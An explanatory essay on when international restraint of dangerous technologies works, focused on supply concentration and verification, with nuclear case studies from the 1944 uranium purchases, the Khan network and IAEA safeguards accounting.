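# When international restraint on dangerous technologies works: supply concentration and verification

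## What restraint means, and the two conditions examined

States and scientists have sometimes declined to build, keep, spread or use a dangerous technology that they could have had. Almost every army does without poison gas, although any country with a chemical industry could make it. In 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before armies relied on them. Yet nine states have nuclear weapons, and armed drones have spread through much of the world. Why has restraint worked in some cases and not in others?

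How dangerous a technology is does not by itself determine whether states will restrain it. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, as Lamberth and Scharre observe in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but governments widely denounce chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament stays out of reach. They attribute the difference to military value, since states give up most readily the weapons they need least. That is surely part of the answer, but a discouraging part, because nobody can do much about how useful a weapon turns out to be. Two other conditions deserve a closer look because governments can observe them and, within limits, change them. The first is supply concentration, where a few producers may control an essential input. The second is verification, where the other parties may be able to catch a cheat before it gains an advantage.

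*Restraint* means deliberately deciding, alone or by agreement, not to develop, hold, spread or use a technology that is within reach. Matthijs Maas, who writes on law and AI, uses the word more narrowly in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), for decisions to hold off indefinitely, but the definition here also includes pauses. Weavers were not showing restraint when they went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, because the idea had not occurred to them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima explosion. Shelving that plan is a better candidate for restraint, provided that the people who shelved it could have built the bomb. Restraint can also apply to technologies that are not weapons. Many countries, for example, forbid heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos that doctors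 then use to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change.

Countries sometimes exercise restraint without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying neutron bombs even though they had no formal agreement, and in the First World War Germany unilaterally withdrew its saw-backed bayonet. Lamberth and Scharre think that legal status makes little difference to whether arms control works, and that fear of retaliation in kind matters much more.

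### Five forms of restraint

A **ban on use** forbids using a technology but may not restrict stockpiles of it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is mainly a ban of this kind. It forbids armies to use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but it doesn't limit a laser's power. Breaches of a ban on use tend to be noticed because somebody gets hurt.

A **ban on possession** goes further and forbids making and stockpiling an item. The treaties against cluster munitions do this but leave everyone free to use the underlying technology. Such a ban is harder to verify because an inspector must establish that something is absent, and a hidden stockpile could be anywhere.

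Under a **numerical cap**, the parties keep the weapon but limit how many they hold. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026) and ended on 5 February 2026. In a podcast episode two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. In August, after the six months had passed, an anniversary article in the Russian daily Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), described the two countries as living without arms control and said Washington had turned down Moscow's offer to prolong the limits.

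**Nonproliferation** means preventing further states or groups from obtaining a technology that some already have. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the powers that already had them keep them for the time being. This form of restraint burdens states unequally by design. It is also the only form that suppliers can pursue by themselves, by refusing to sell.

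A **moratorium** is a pause for a stated time or until stated conditions are met. In the 1970s, molecular biologists called one on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. A pause is easier to agree on than a permanent ban because people give up less. It also raises the awkward question of who decides when the conditions are met.

Whether restraint has "worked" depends on which form is meant. Nonproliferation can succeed completely while countries that already have nuclear weapons build thousands more warheads, and a ban on use can hold for decades while arsenals grow.

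### Supply concentration

*Supply concentration* means that a technology depends on an input that only a few producers can make and that is slow to replace. The input may be a material, such as the enriched uranium in a bomb, or a precursor, which here means a chemical used to make a chemical weapon agent. For AI, the obvious candidate is compute, the processing power used to train or run models, which engineers measure in operations or chips. Three quantities measure how concentrated a supply is.

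Supply concentration depends first on the number of independent suppliers. For purposes of restraint, five firms in one country are nearly one supplier, because all five are subject to the same export control, a national rule that requires permission to sell listed goods or knowledge abroad. Two firms in rival countries count separately, since either government can undo the other's refusal by letting its own firm sell. A *chokepoint* is a single step in the supply chain that every user must pass through and that few actors control.

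The time and cost of building another source also matter, because they set a rough limit on how long refusal can work by itself. If a determined newcomer needs ten years to make the input at home, refusal delays it by ten years, less any progress it has already made in secret. Refusal may also prompt a customer to start building its own source, since it can no longer buy the input.

The last quantity is civilian demand for the input. Germany's first large gas attack of the First World War, at Ypres, used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that waterworks use to disinfect drinking water. No group of suppliers could have kept it from armies without also keeping it from waterworks. Weapon-grade uranium has few civilian customers, so a seller loses little by withholding it, and a buyer has trouble finding a civilian pretext for buying it. Large civilian demand also draws in new producers,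 so a chokepoint in a booming industry is likely to erode faster than one in a small one, unless the input is extraordinarily hard to make.

Limiting supply is an attractive basis for restraint because it requires only the suppliers' consent. When a state cannot buy the input, restraint does not depend on that state signing an agreement, admitting inspectors or being honest.

### Verification

Agreements between rivals cannot rely on refusal to sell, since each side can usually make the weapon itself. They need *verification*, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the United States Congress, states, "No treaty is '100% verifiable'". The sensible measure of verification is the chance of detecting a significant violation early enough to respond.

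The word "significant" in that definition excludes trivial violations, such as a few undeclared rifles under a limit on armies, but includes a single undeclared nuclear bomb, which might change a war. American officials in the 1970s accepted a treaty as "adequately verifiable" if they could expect to find militarily significant violations in time to offset them. Reagan administration officials argued that even militarily harmless cheating did political damage if the Soviet Union seemed able to break treaties at will, so they demanded the ability to detect that as well. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two standards looked much alike once officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.

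Inspectors must detect a violation before the violator gains an advantage, so their success depends on the speed of the violation as well as on their skill. Suppose they have a one-in-five chance of noticing a violation each month, independently of other months. If the violator needs a year to gain an advantage, the inspectors will catch it in time with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. If it needs only two months, the probability falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36%. This is why nuclear negotiators pay so much attention to *breakout time*, the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so.

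States gather the evidence in several ways. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses to monitor others without entering their territory. It would run most of these even without a treaty. Inspectors on the ground see more, but only where an agreement lets them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations system's nuclear inspectorate, applies *safeguards*, which are the accounting, surveillance and inspection it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request.

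Once governments have evidence, they still have to decide whether it shows a violation, a step the Congressional Research Service calls essentially political. Writing on the lessons of nuclear treaties, Ifft asks whether anyone can detect an activity and then who decides that it is illegal. Governments must then decide how to respond. Many American critics of the Cold War treaties believed that Washington would do nothing even if it caught the Soviet Union cheating, because it lacked either the weapons or the will. If they were right, better satellites would not have improved enforcement.

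### Why inspection is harder for some technologies

A technology is *dual use* if it has both civilian and military or harmful uses. The same kind of rocket can lift a weather satellite or a warhead. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so the label alone does not separate the technologies that are easy to restrain from those that are hard. Two other properties are more useful for telling them apart.

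*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the civilian use of a technology from the prohibited one. A battleship's heavy armour and enormous guns distinguish it from a freighter even in a photograph. When the two uses look alike from outside, the observer has to get closer, stay longer or look inside.

*Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector would see besides the thing inspected. For example, an inspector checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones will also see its motors, batteries and production methods, which may serve a dozen commercial products and several unrelated military programmes.

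Low distinguishability increases how much an inspector has to see, and high integration increases how much each inspection reveals about the host. Together they worsen the *transparency–security trade-off*, in which access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal secrets a rival could exploit. For example, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who check a military base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to give the inspecting side enough access to trust it and leave the inspected side safe enough to sign it. For some technologies, no level of access may do both. Rivals will then fail to agree on a limit, even if both would benefit from one and are acting in good faith.

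### How to judge success

Restraint has succeeded to the extent that the world differs from what would probably have happened otherwise. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) apply this idea to treaties. They define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance does not show that an agreement is deep. They compare the problem to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three quarters. She hears equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that the orchestras with less practice chose easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Arms control between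 adversaries remains rare, as Vaynman notes, so the agreements that exist are not a random sample.

Helm and Sprinz (2000) turned the comparison into a measure for environmental agreements by adding a second reference point, the best outcome that the parties could have reached together. The score is the improvement that actually occurred divided by the improvement that was possible:

(actual outcome − outcome without the agreement) ÷ (best joint outcome − outcome without the agreement)

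An invented case shows how the score works for weapons. Ten states would have built some weapon without a treaty, four have built it, and the best outcome is none. The score is (4 − 10) ÷ (0 − 10), or 0.6. If only five states would have built it without the treaty, the score falls to 0.2, even though the treaty and the four arsenals are the same. The score therefore depends on how many states would have built the weapon without the treaty, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this number from the state of affairs when the parties signed, or from the trend before that. They admit that both estimates are crude, but some such estimate is unavoidable. A treaty's own obligations cannot serve as the standard, and rival methods of measurement agree on this, according to *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*.

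Restraint can also succeed temporarily. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty both constrained the superpowers before the treaties collapsed, and it would be odd to call either a plain failure.

Three mistakes are common in judging these cases, and the simplest is counting signatures. A signature records a promise, and the states whose promises matter most may not have signed. For example, most of the world's countries have joined the treaty against anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

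A subtler mistake is to credit a treaty with restraint when nobody wanted the weapon. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on the last day of 2012. The American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told the Senate that the treaty "simply codifies unilateral announced intentions and reductions". Even full compliance would therefore have been almost no evidence that the treaty did anything. Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog warns against the opposite error. Once a state has given up a technology, observers tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would have raced for it if it had been workable. Sometimes the records show real worry about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion, so finding out whether anyone wanted the weapon requires checking the archives.

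The remaining mistake is to overlook secret violations. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a large weapons programme in breach of it, yet for years the public record suggested that the treaty was working. When verification is weak, a clean record is likely whether or not anyone is cheating, so it is very little evidence of compliance. It is much better evidence when inspections are frequent and intrusive.

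## Nuclear suppliers, from near-monopoly to the spread of the centrifuge

Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that producing *fissile material* is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Designing the bomb is easier. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from published literature, and they produced a credible design within about three years.

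The material for a bomb can be made in two ways. *Enrichment* raises the proportion of uranium-235 in natural uranium, and enrichment plants can also make fuel for power stations. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and *reprocessing* extracts it from the used fuel. Suppliers can therefore try to prevent bombs by withholding the ore, the finished material or the equipment for making it. Governments have tried all three, beginning with the ore.

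### Buying up the ore

On 13 June 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement creating the Combined Development Trust. Its main purpose was to secure uranium and thorium in countries outside American and British control, according to an editorial note to a memorandum by Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, directed the buying. To keep Congress from noticing, the project moved tens of millions of dollars into his personal bank account, according to the Nuclear Museum. The most important source was the Belgian Congo, which had the richest uranium ore in the world. Under a 1944 agreement published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, a Belgian company was to deliver ore containing about 3.4 million pounds of uranium oxide.

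By 1945, the scheme looked successful for current production but weaker for future supply. In a letter in the Office of the Historian collection, the Trust reported that its group of nations controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium. But Sweden held 40% of the large lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop, and the group controlled only 35% of the low-grade deposits that somebody might mine, regardless of cost, in ten years or more. The rest of those were in Russia and Argentina. The 35% mattered more than the 97%, because a government that badly wants a bomb does not much care what its uranium costs.

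Groves was more hopeful. He told the committee overseeing the Trust that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian. Without such deposits, the Soviet Union mined poorer ore in Central Asia and took uranium from Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. It also had experts who had worked with radioactive ore for decades. Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters* recounts that a Central Asian mine had sent its ore abroad before the First World War, and that the collapse of this trade left the material to Soviet scientists. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb, to the "profound shock" of the United States and Britain, as The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre* puts it.

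The purchases probably slowed the Soviet nuclear programme somewhat, since its physicists relied partly on captured German uranium for their first reactor. They also gave Belgium, as the seller, a claim on the buyers. By 1951 it was asking about money for its own atomic programme, according to the Office of the Historian's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*.

### Enrichment as leverage

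Uranium ore was plentiful, but few governments could afford an enrichment plant like the wartime one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. That plant employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). Through the 1960s, the United States was almost the only seller of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc, and the most common type of power reactor could not run without it.

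The United States used this position to set terms. A buyer had to promise peaceful use and accept inspection, and it usually needed American consent before reprocessing the fuel. The buyer also knew that the United States could stop deliveries. But this leverage lasted only while the buyer had no other supplier. Around 1980, the United States cut off fuel for India's Tarapur power station because India would not accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, and France took over the supply.

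The leverage also gave customers a reason to build their own plants. In March 1970, West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed to develop the *gas centrifuge*, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium isotopes by weight. Their joint company was Urenco. Nuclear Engineering International suggests that European governments were preoccupied with escaping an American monopoly on reactor fuel, which may be why they paid too little attention to who else might want the centrifuge.

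American officials had seen the danger much earlier. In 1954, Washington forbade a company in occupied Germany to sell centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015). Brazil still acquired some by the end of the decade. In 1960, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission warned that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop the technology (National Security Archive, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk*, 2012). He wanted the West Germans and the Dutch to classify their work. But classification came too late to protect the basic idea. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed a simple and reliable centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, had already repeated the work at the University of Virginia, and his unclassified report was circulating.

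### Rules for exporters

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, unless the IAEA applies safeguards to the material involved. The treaty does not list the equipment, so a group of exporting countries began meeting in 1971, under the Swiss official Claude Zangger, to write a list. In 1974 the group, known as the Zangger Committee, published its *trigger list*, so called because exporting anything on it triggers the demand for safeguards. The committee interprets the treaty, and all its members are parties to the treaty.

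In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India called the explosion peaceful, and it had not violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had never joined. France, a major exporter, had not joined either, so the Zangger Committee could not bring all the important sellers together. Seven governments, including France and the Soviet Union, therefore started meeting separately in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has since grown to 48 governments.

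The group's guidelines have two parts. Part 1 covers goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment. Before selling them, a government should obtain the buyer's promise not to use them for nuclear explosives, along with safeguards, physical protection and a say over any resale. It should be especially reluctant to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants. Since 1992, the guidelines have required buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, including those that use no imports.

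Part 2, which the group added in 1992 after inspectors uncovered Iraq's purchases, covers dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals. Too many legitimate customers buy these goods for governments to refuse all sales, so officials have to judge each buyer and its stated purpose. A government that refuses a sale tells the others, and they should not make the same sale without consulting it. This prevents a refused buyer from simply turning to another member of the group.

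The guidelines are not legally binding in themselves, and each government applies them through its own export controls. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a change, though a determined large member can press all the others for an exception.

In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all nuclear activities, although India was still outside the treaty and had tested weapons again in 1998. India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to inspectors and reaffirmed its moratorium on testing. Supporters of the exemption said inspectors would gain access to reactors that had been closed to them. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Both arguments were plausible. The requirement still applied to other countries, but exempting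 the country whose test had prompted the group's creation made it harder to defend as a general principle. China went on to sell Pakistan more reactors, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 covered them.

### The Khan network

Pakistan decided to seek nuclear weapons in about 1972, and India's test made the effort more urgent. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was then working for a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that the partner was in a hurry to install a German centrifuge and gave Khan access to a lot of design data. He left for Pakistan in 1975 with designs for several machines, and he knew which European firms could supply the parts.

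Those contacts mattered as much as the drawings. Pakistan sent purchasing agents to its embassies and bought dual-use equipment from several suppliers. It had also pursued reprocessing at first, but the United States pressed other countries not to help, which may have led Pakistan to concentrate on centrifuges. The United States tried to slow the centrifuge programme too, though the National Security Archive describes the effort as half-hearted because Cold War priorities came first. Pakistan tested its nuclear weapons in 1998.

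Khan had meanwhile become a seller. Iran obtained centrifuge blueprints through a foreign intermediary in about 1987 and eventually acquired some 2,000 components. In 1997, Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200, then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. North Korea reportedly received designs, a few machines and a shopping list for making thousands more. Wood and colleagues report that Khan also approached Iraq, which declined because it feared a sting operation. In *Nuclear Proliferation Concerns*, Heinonen finds that Iran, Libya and North Korea appear to have started with European vendors around 1987 and turned to Khan only between 1993 and 1996.

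Splitting the purchases among several countries made the network hard to detect. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge components, firms in Turkey and South Africa worked on other equipment, and traders in Dubai moved goods on to the customer. An official who saw one order might see only precision metal parts for a trading company. Export controls in the main nuclear countries could not catch goods made in a country that had never been a nuclear supplier and had weak rules, so the network could bypass the Western chokepoint.

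In October 2003, American and British intelligence had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials found containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December. When IAEA inspectors examined the Libyan centrifuge components and machine shop in January 2004, they found everything still in unopened boxes. After months of denials, Pakistan admitted that Khan had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The United Nations Security Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to adopt export controls and make private trafficking in these technologies a crime. Wood and colleagues consider the measure important but hard to carry out in poor countries.

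### Kemp's study

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that better policing of suppliers would not solve the problem the Khan affair exposed, because a state can now build centrifuges without buying anything that exporters control. He examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and read previously secret American and British studies. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. That interview gives the number of programmes as 21.

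Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In a separate count, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. He thinks several of the others could have done the same.

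One of the American experiments shows how small such an effort could be. In the early 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to develop a centrifuge, partly to find out how easily others could do it. A team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the components and ran a working group of connected machines within 15 months. They had Zippe's design to start from and American industry around them, so a poor country could hardly expect to match their speed. Union Carbide's analysts allowed for that when they estimated how long other countries would need to produce bomb material. The National Security Archive papers give these figures, in years:

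| Type of country, with the 1960 examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of US work | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (Germany, Sweden) | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 | about 9, with some imported equipment | about 7, with some imported equipment |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8, with outside help | not possible | about 9, with advisers and imported equipment |

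On the 1964 figures, secrecy would have delayed an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two. Intermediate countries would still have had to import some equipment, and the least industrial ones would also have needed foreign advisers. Kemp claims that nearly all states can now manage without either. In his view, the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary workshops improved while the bomb stayed the same. By 2014, he estimated, a plant that could make one bomb's worth of uranium a year might cost as little as $20 million. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

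Such a plant would also be hard to find, because it draws little power. Wood and colleagues calculate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about as much power per square metre as a food services business, while the older technology uses more than sixty times as much. An openly civilian plant is also a concern, because one that fuels a single commercial reactor could make enough material for dozens of weapons a year. Wanting secure fuel is a believable reason to build one, since even if a country paid triple the market price for its own enrichment, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more.

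Kemp concludes that policy should shift its focus from technology to the reasons states want weapons. He would keep export controls because they still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and to pursue other routes to a bomb.

### What the controls bought

The states that sought weapons took far longer than Kemp's figures might suggest. Iran received its first blueprints in 1987 and began testing its first complete group of 164 centrifuges in April 2006. Excluding the roughly two years when it suspended enrichment, that took about 17 years, nearly double Union Carbide's longest estimate for reaching bomb material. Iraq started its centrifuge programme in the 1980s and made little progress until disaffected German engineers helped. It tested a modified Urenco design only just before the 1991 Gulf War, and it planned a 500-machine plant for 1996. Libya became interested in the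 early 1980s. Twenty years later, despite help from a European expert, it told the IAEA that it had never produced a working centrifuge.

Export controls do not explain all of this delay. Kemp points out that a state must also know how to run a research programme, and he thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mainly at that. But he also says that technology barriers make such weaknesses worse. The countries that found centrifuges easy to develop were often not the ones seeking bombs. Italy and Sweden, for example, both developed centrifuges and went no further. Since the late 1970s, only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued nuclear weapons, according to *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). If those regimes are also worse at organising research, export controls may slow the states that most need slowing, even though they would hardly hinder a well-run industrial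 country.

Controls also expose programmes, because a buyer that cannot order openly has to use middlemen, who leave records and can become informants. In the 1980s, intelligence analysts followed Iraqi purchasing agents in Europe and came to suspect a centrifuge programme, but they did not learn its full extent until inspectors entered Iraq after the war. Libya's programme ended after intelligence services traced its suppliers, although by then the Khan network had been selling for some sixteen years.

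But this benefit depends on the state continuing to buy abroad. A state that makes everything at home leaves no such trail, and stricter controls give it more reason to do so. According to Jenkins, Kemp accepts that working alone slows a state down, because it has to develop the technology and solve problems itself. Whether the delay is worth the lost visibility depends on what other governments do with the time and whether inspectors can get access another way. Delay did not stop North Korea, one of Khan's customers. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Summary of North Korea's Known Gas Centrifuge Program* estimates that the country had made between 250 and 1,000 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium by the end of 2017.

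### The forecasts and the record

In the early 1960s, many people expected the bomb to spread quickly. Time's *Atoms at Retail* said that "Mao, Castro, Nasser or whoever" might soon have one. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975.

By 1975 there were seven nuclear-armed countries, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and India, which had tested a device but not yet built a stockpile. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and Libya all worked towards a weapon but stopped, or had to stop, before they had one. Historians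 disagree about how many other countries belong on that list, since some only kept the option open.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record also looks good. Writing in 2014, Jenkins counted only nine members known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining, and said that all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. But North Korea does not fit that description, since it joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

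Helm and Sprinz's score gives a rough estimate of how much of this was due to restraint. Suppose that without nonproliferation efforts there would have been 15 nuclear states by 1975, Kennedy's lower figure, and that the best possible outcome was to stay at the four that existed in 1963. The score is then (7 − 15) ÷ (4 − 15), or about 0.73. But Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, so he had good reason to stress the danger. If only nine states would have had weapons by 1975 without those efforts, the score falls to 0.4.

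Kennedy's forecast was badly wrong, but the Atomic Energy Commission's warning about skills was more accurate. The commission said in 1960 that 20 to 30 other countries could develop centrifuges, and Kemp later found 20 countries that had worked on them. Most of those countries never built a bomb. Supply controls cannot explain why a country that already has centrifuges does not build one, but security guarantees, the threat of sanctions or a lack of interest might.

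## Nuclear safeguards and the accounting of uranium and plutonium

A country that can build its own centrifuges no longer depends on foreign sellers. Other governments then have to rely on its promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to make a bomb, and on IAEA inspectors who check whether it is keeping that promise.

### What the members promised

The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition, and all other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the United Nations disarmament office's copy of the text, sets out each group's obligations to the other.

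Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In exchange, they keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy, and members with equipment and know-how promise to help the others develop it. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and provides no inspectors to verify it.

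The right to nuclear energy makes the inspectors' job harder. The treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, as long as the purpose is peaceful and the material is under safeguards. A member can therefore lawfully build much of what it would need for a bomb. It can also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The members kept this right to withdraw when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

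### From declaration to Security Council

Under safeguards, a state first declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where, and describes the layout of each plant. Inspectors then compare the drawings with the building, since an extra pipe could carry material past the instruments. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), operators in the early years did not have to send this description until six months before starting up. By then the plant was already built, so the IAEA had to retrofit its equipment. The IAEA now expects notice as soon as a government decides to build a plant.

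The operator keeps accounts much as a warehouse does. At each stocktaking, it works out the *material unaccounted for*, which is the difference between the amount in the books and the amount on the premises:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 110 kg at the end of the year, but staff find 109 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for. If the plant only stores sealed fuel rods, staff can count them, and any discrepancy needs investigating. If it processes liquids and powders, there will almost always be a discrepancy, because material sticks to pipes and measurements are inexact.

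Inspectors check these figures themselves by comparing the books with shipping documents, measuring a sample of the items and sending small quantities to IAEA laboratories. They also have to anticipate tricks. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms lists several, such as replacing real fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another site until the inspection is over. Dummies are easier to spot under water, where used fuel gives off a blue glow that inspectors can see through a special viewer.

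Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it does not keep anyone out. Inspectors also check an operator's activities through *environmental sampling*, in which they wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory examines the particles collected. Some instruments need only picograms (trillionths of a gram) of material. Particles from an enrichment plant show how highly the uranium was enriched, so inspectors who find weapon-grade particles have reason to doubt an operator who claims to make only reactor fuel.

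If the evidence points to a breach, the IAEA's director general reports it to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA has no power to punish anyone, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either. These five are also the countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

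The IAEA's inspectorate is small for its workload. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility, and large plants need far more.

### How much material, and how soon

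To judge how much missing material matters, IAEA inspectors use the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It includes material lost in manufacturing, so it is larger than the amount in the finished weapon. For plutonium it is 8 kg, while the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

Inspectors also need a deadline for detecting a loss, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The table gives the IAEA's estimates of the time needed to make a bomb's metal parts and its standard timeliness goals for detection.

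| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

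A state with plutonium metal might finish the bomb parts in ten days, while inspectors aim to notice the diversion within a month. The ten-day estimate assumes that the state has all its workshops ready, has practised with dummy parts and has already made the rest of the bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Under those assumptions, the monthly goal does not meet that rule for metal. Few states would be so well prepared, but one that had prepared in secret would be the most dangerous.

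### What accounting can miss

The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation) when a reprocessing plant balances its plutonium accounts. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody takes anything, the accounts will be off by more than 80 kg in about one year in three.

Suppose inspectors raise an alarm only when the apparent loss is so large that measurement error alone would produce it in one year out of twenty. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, the threshold is 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. Diverting 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. For that chance to reach 95%, someone would have to divert about 263 kg, or more than thirty significant quantities.

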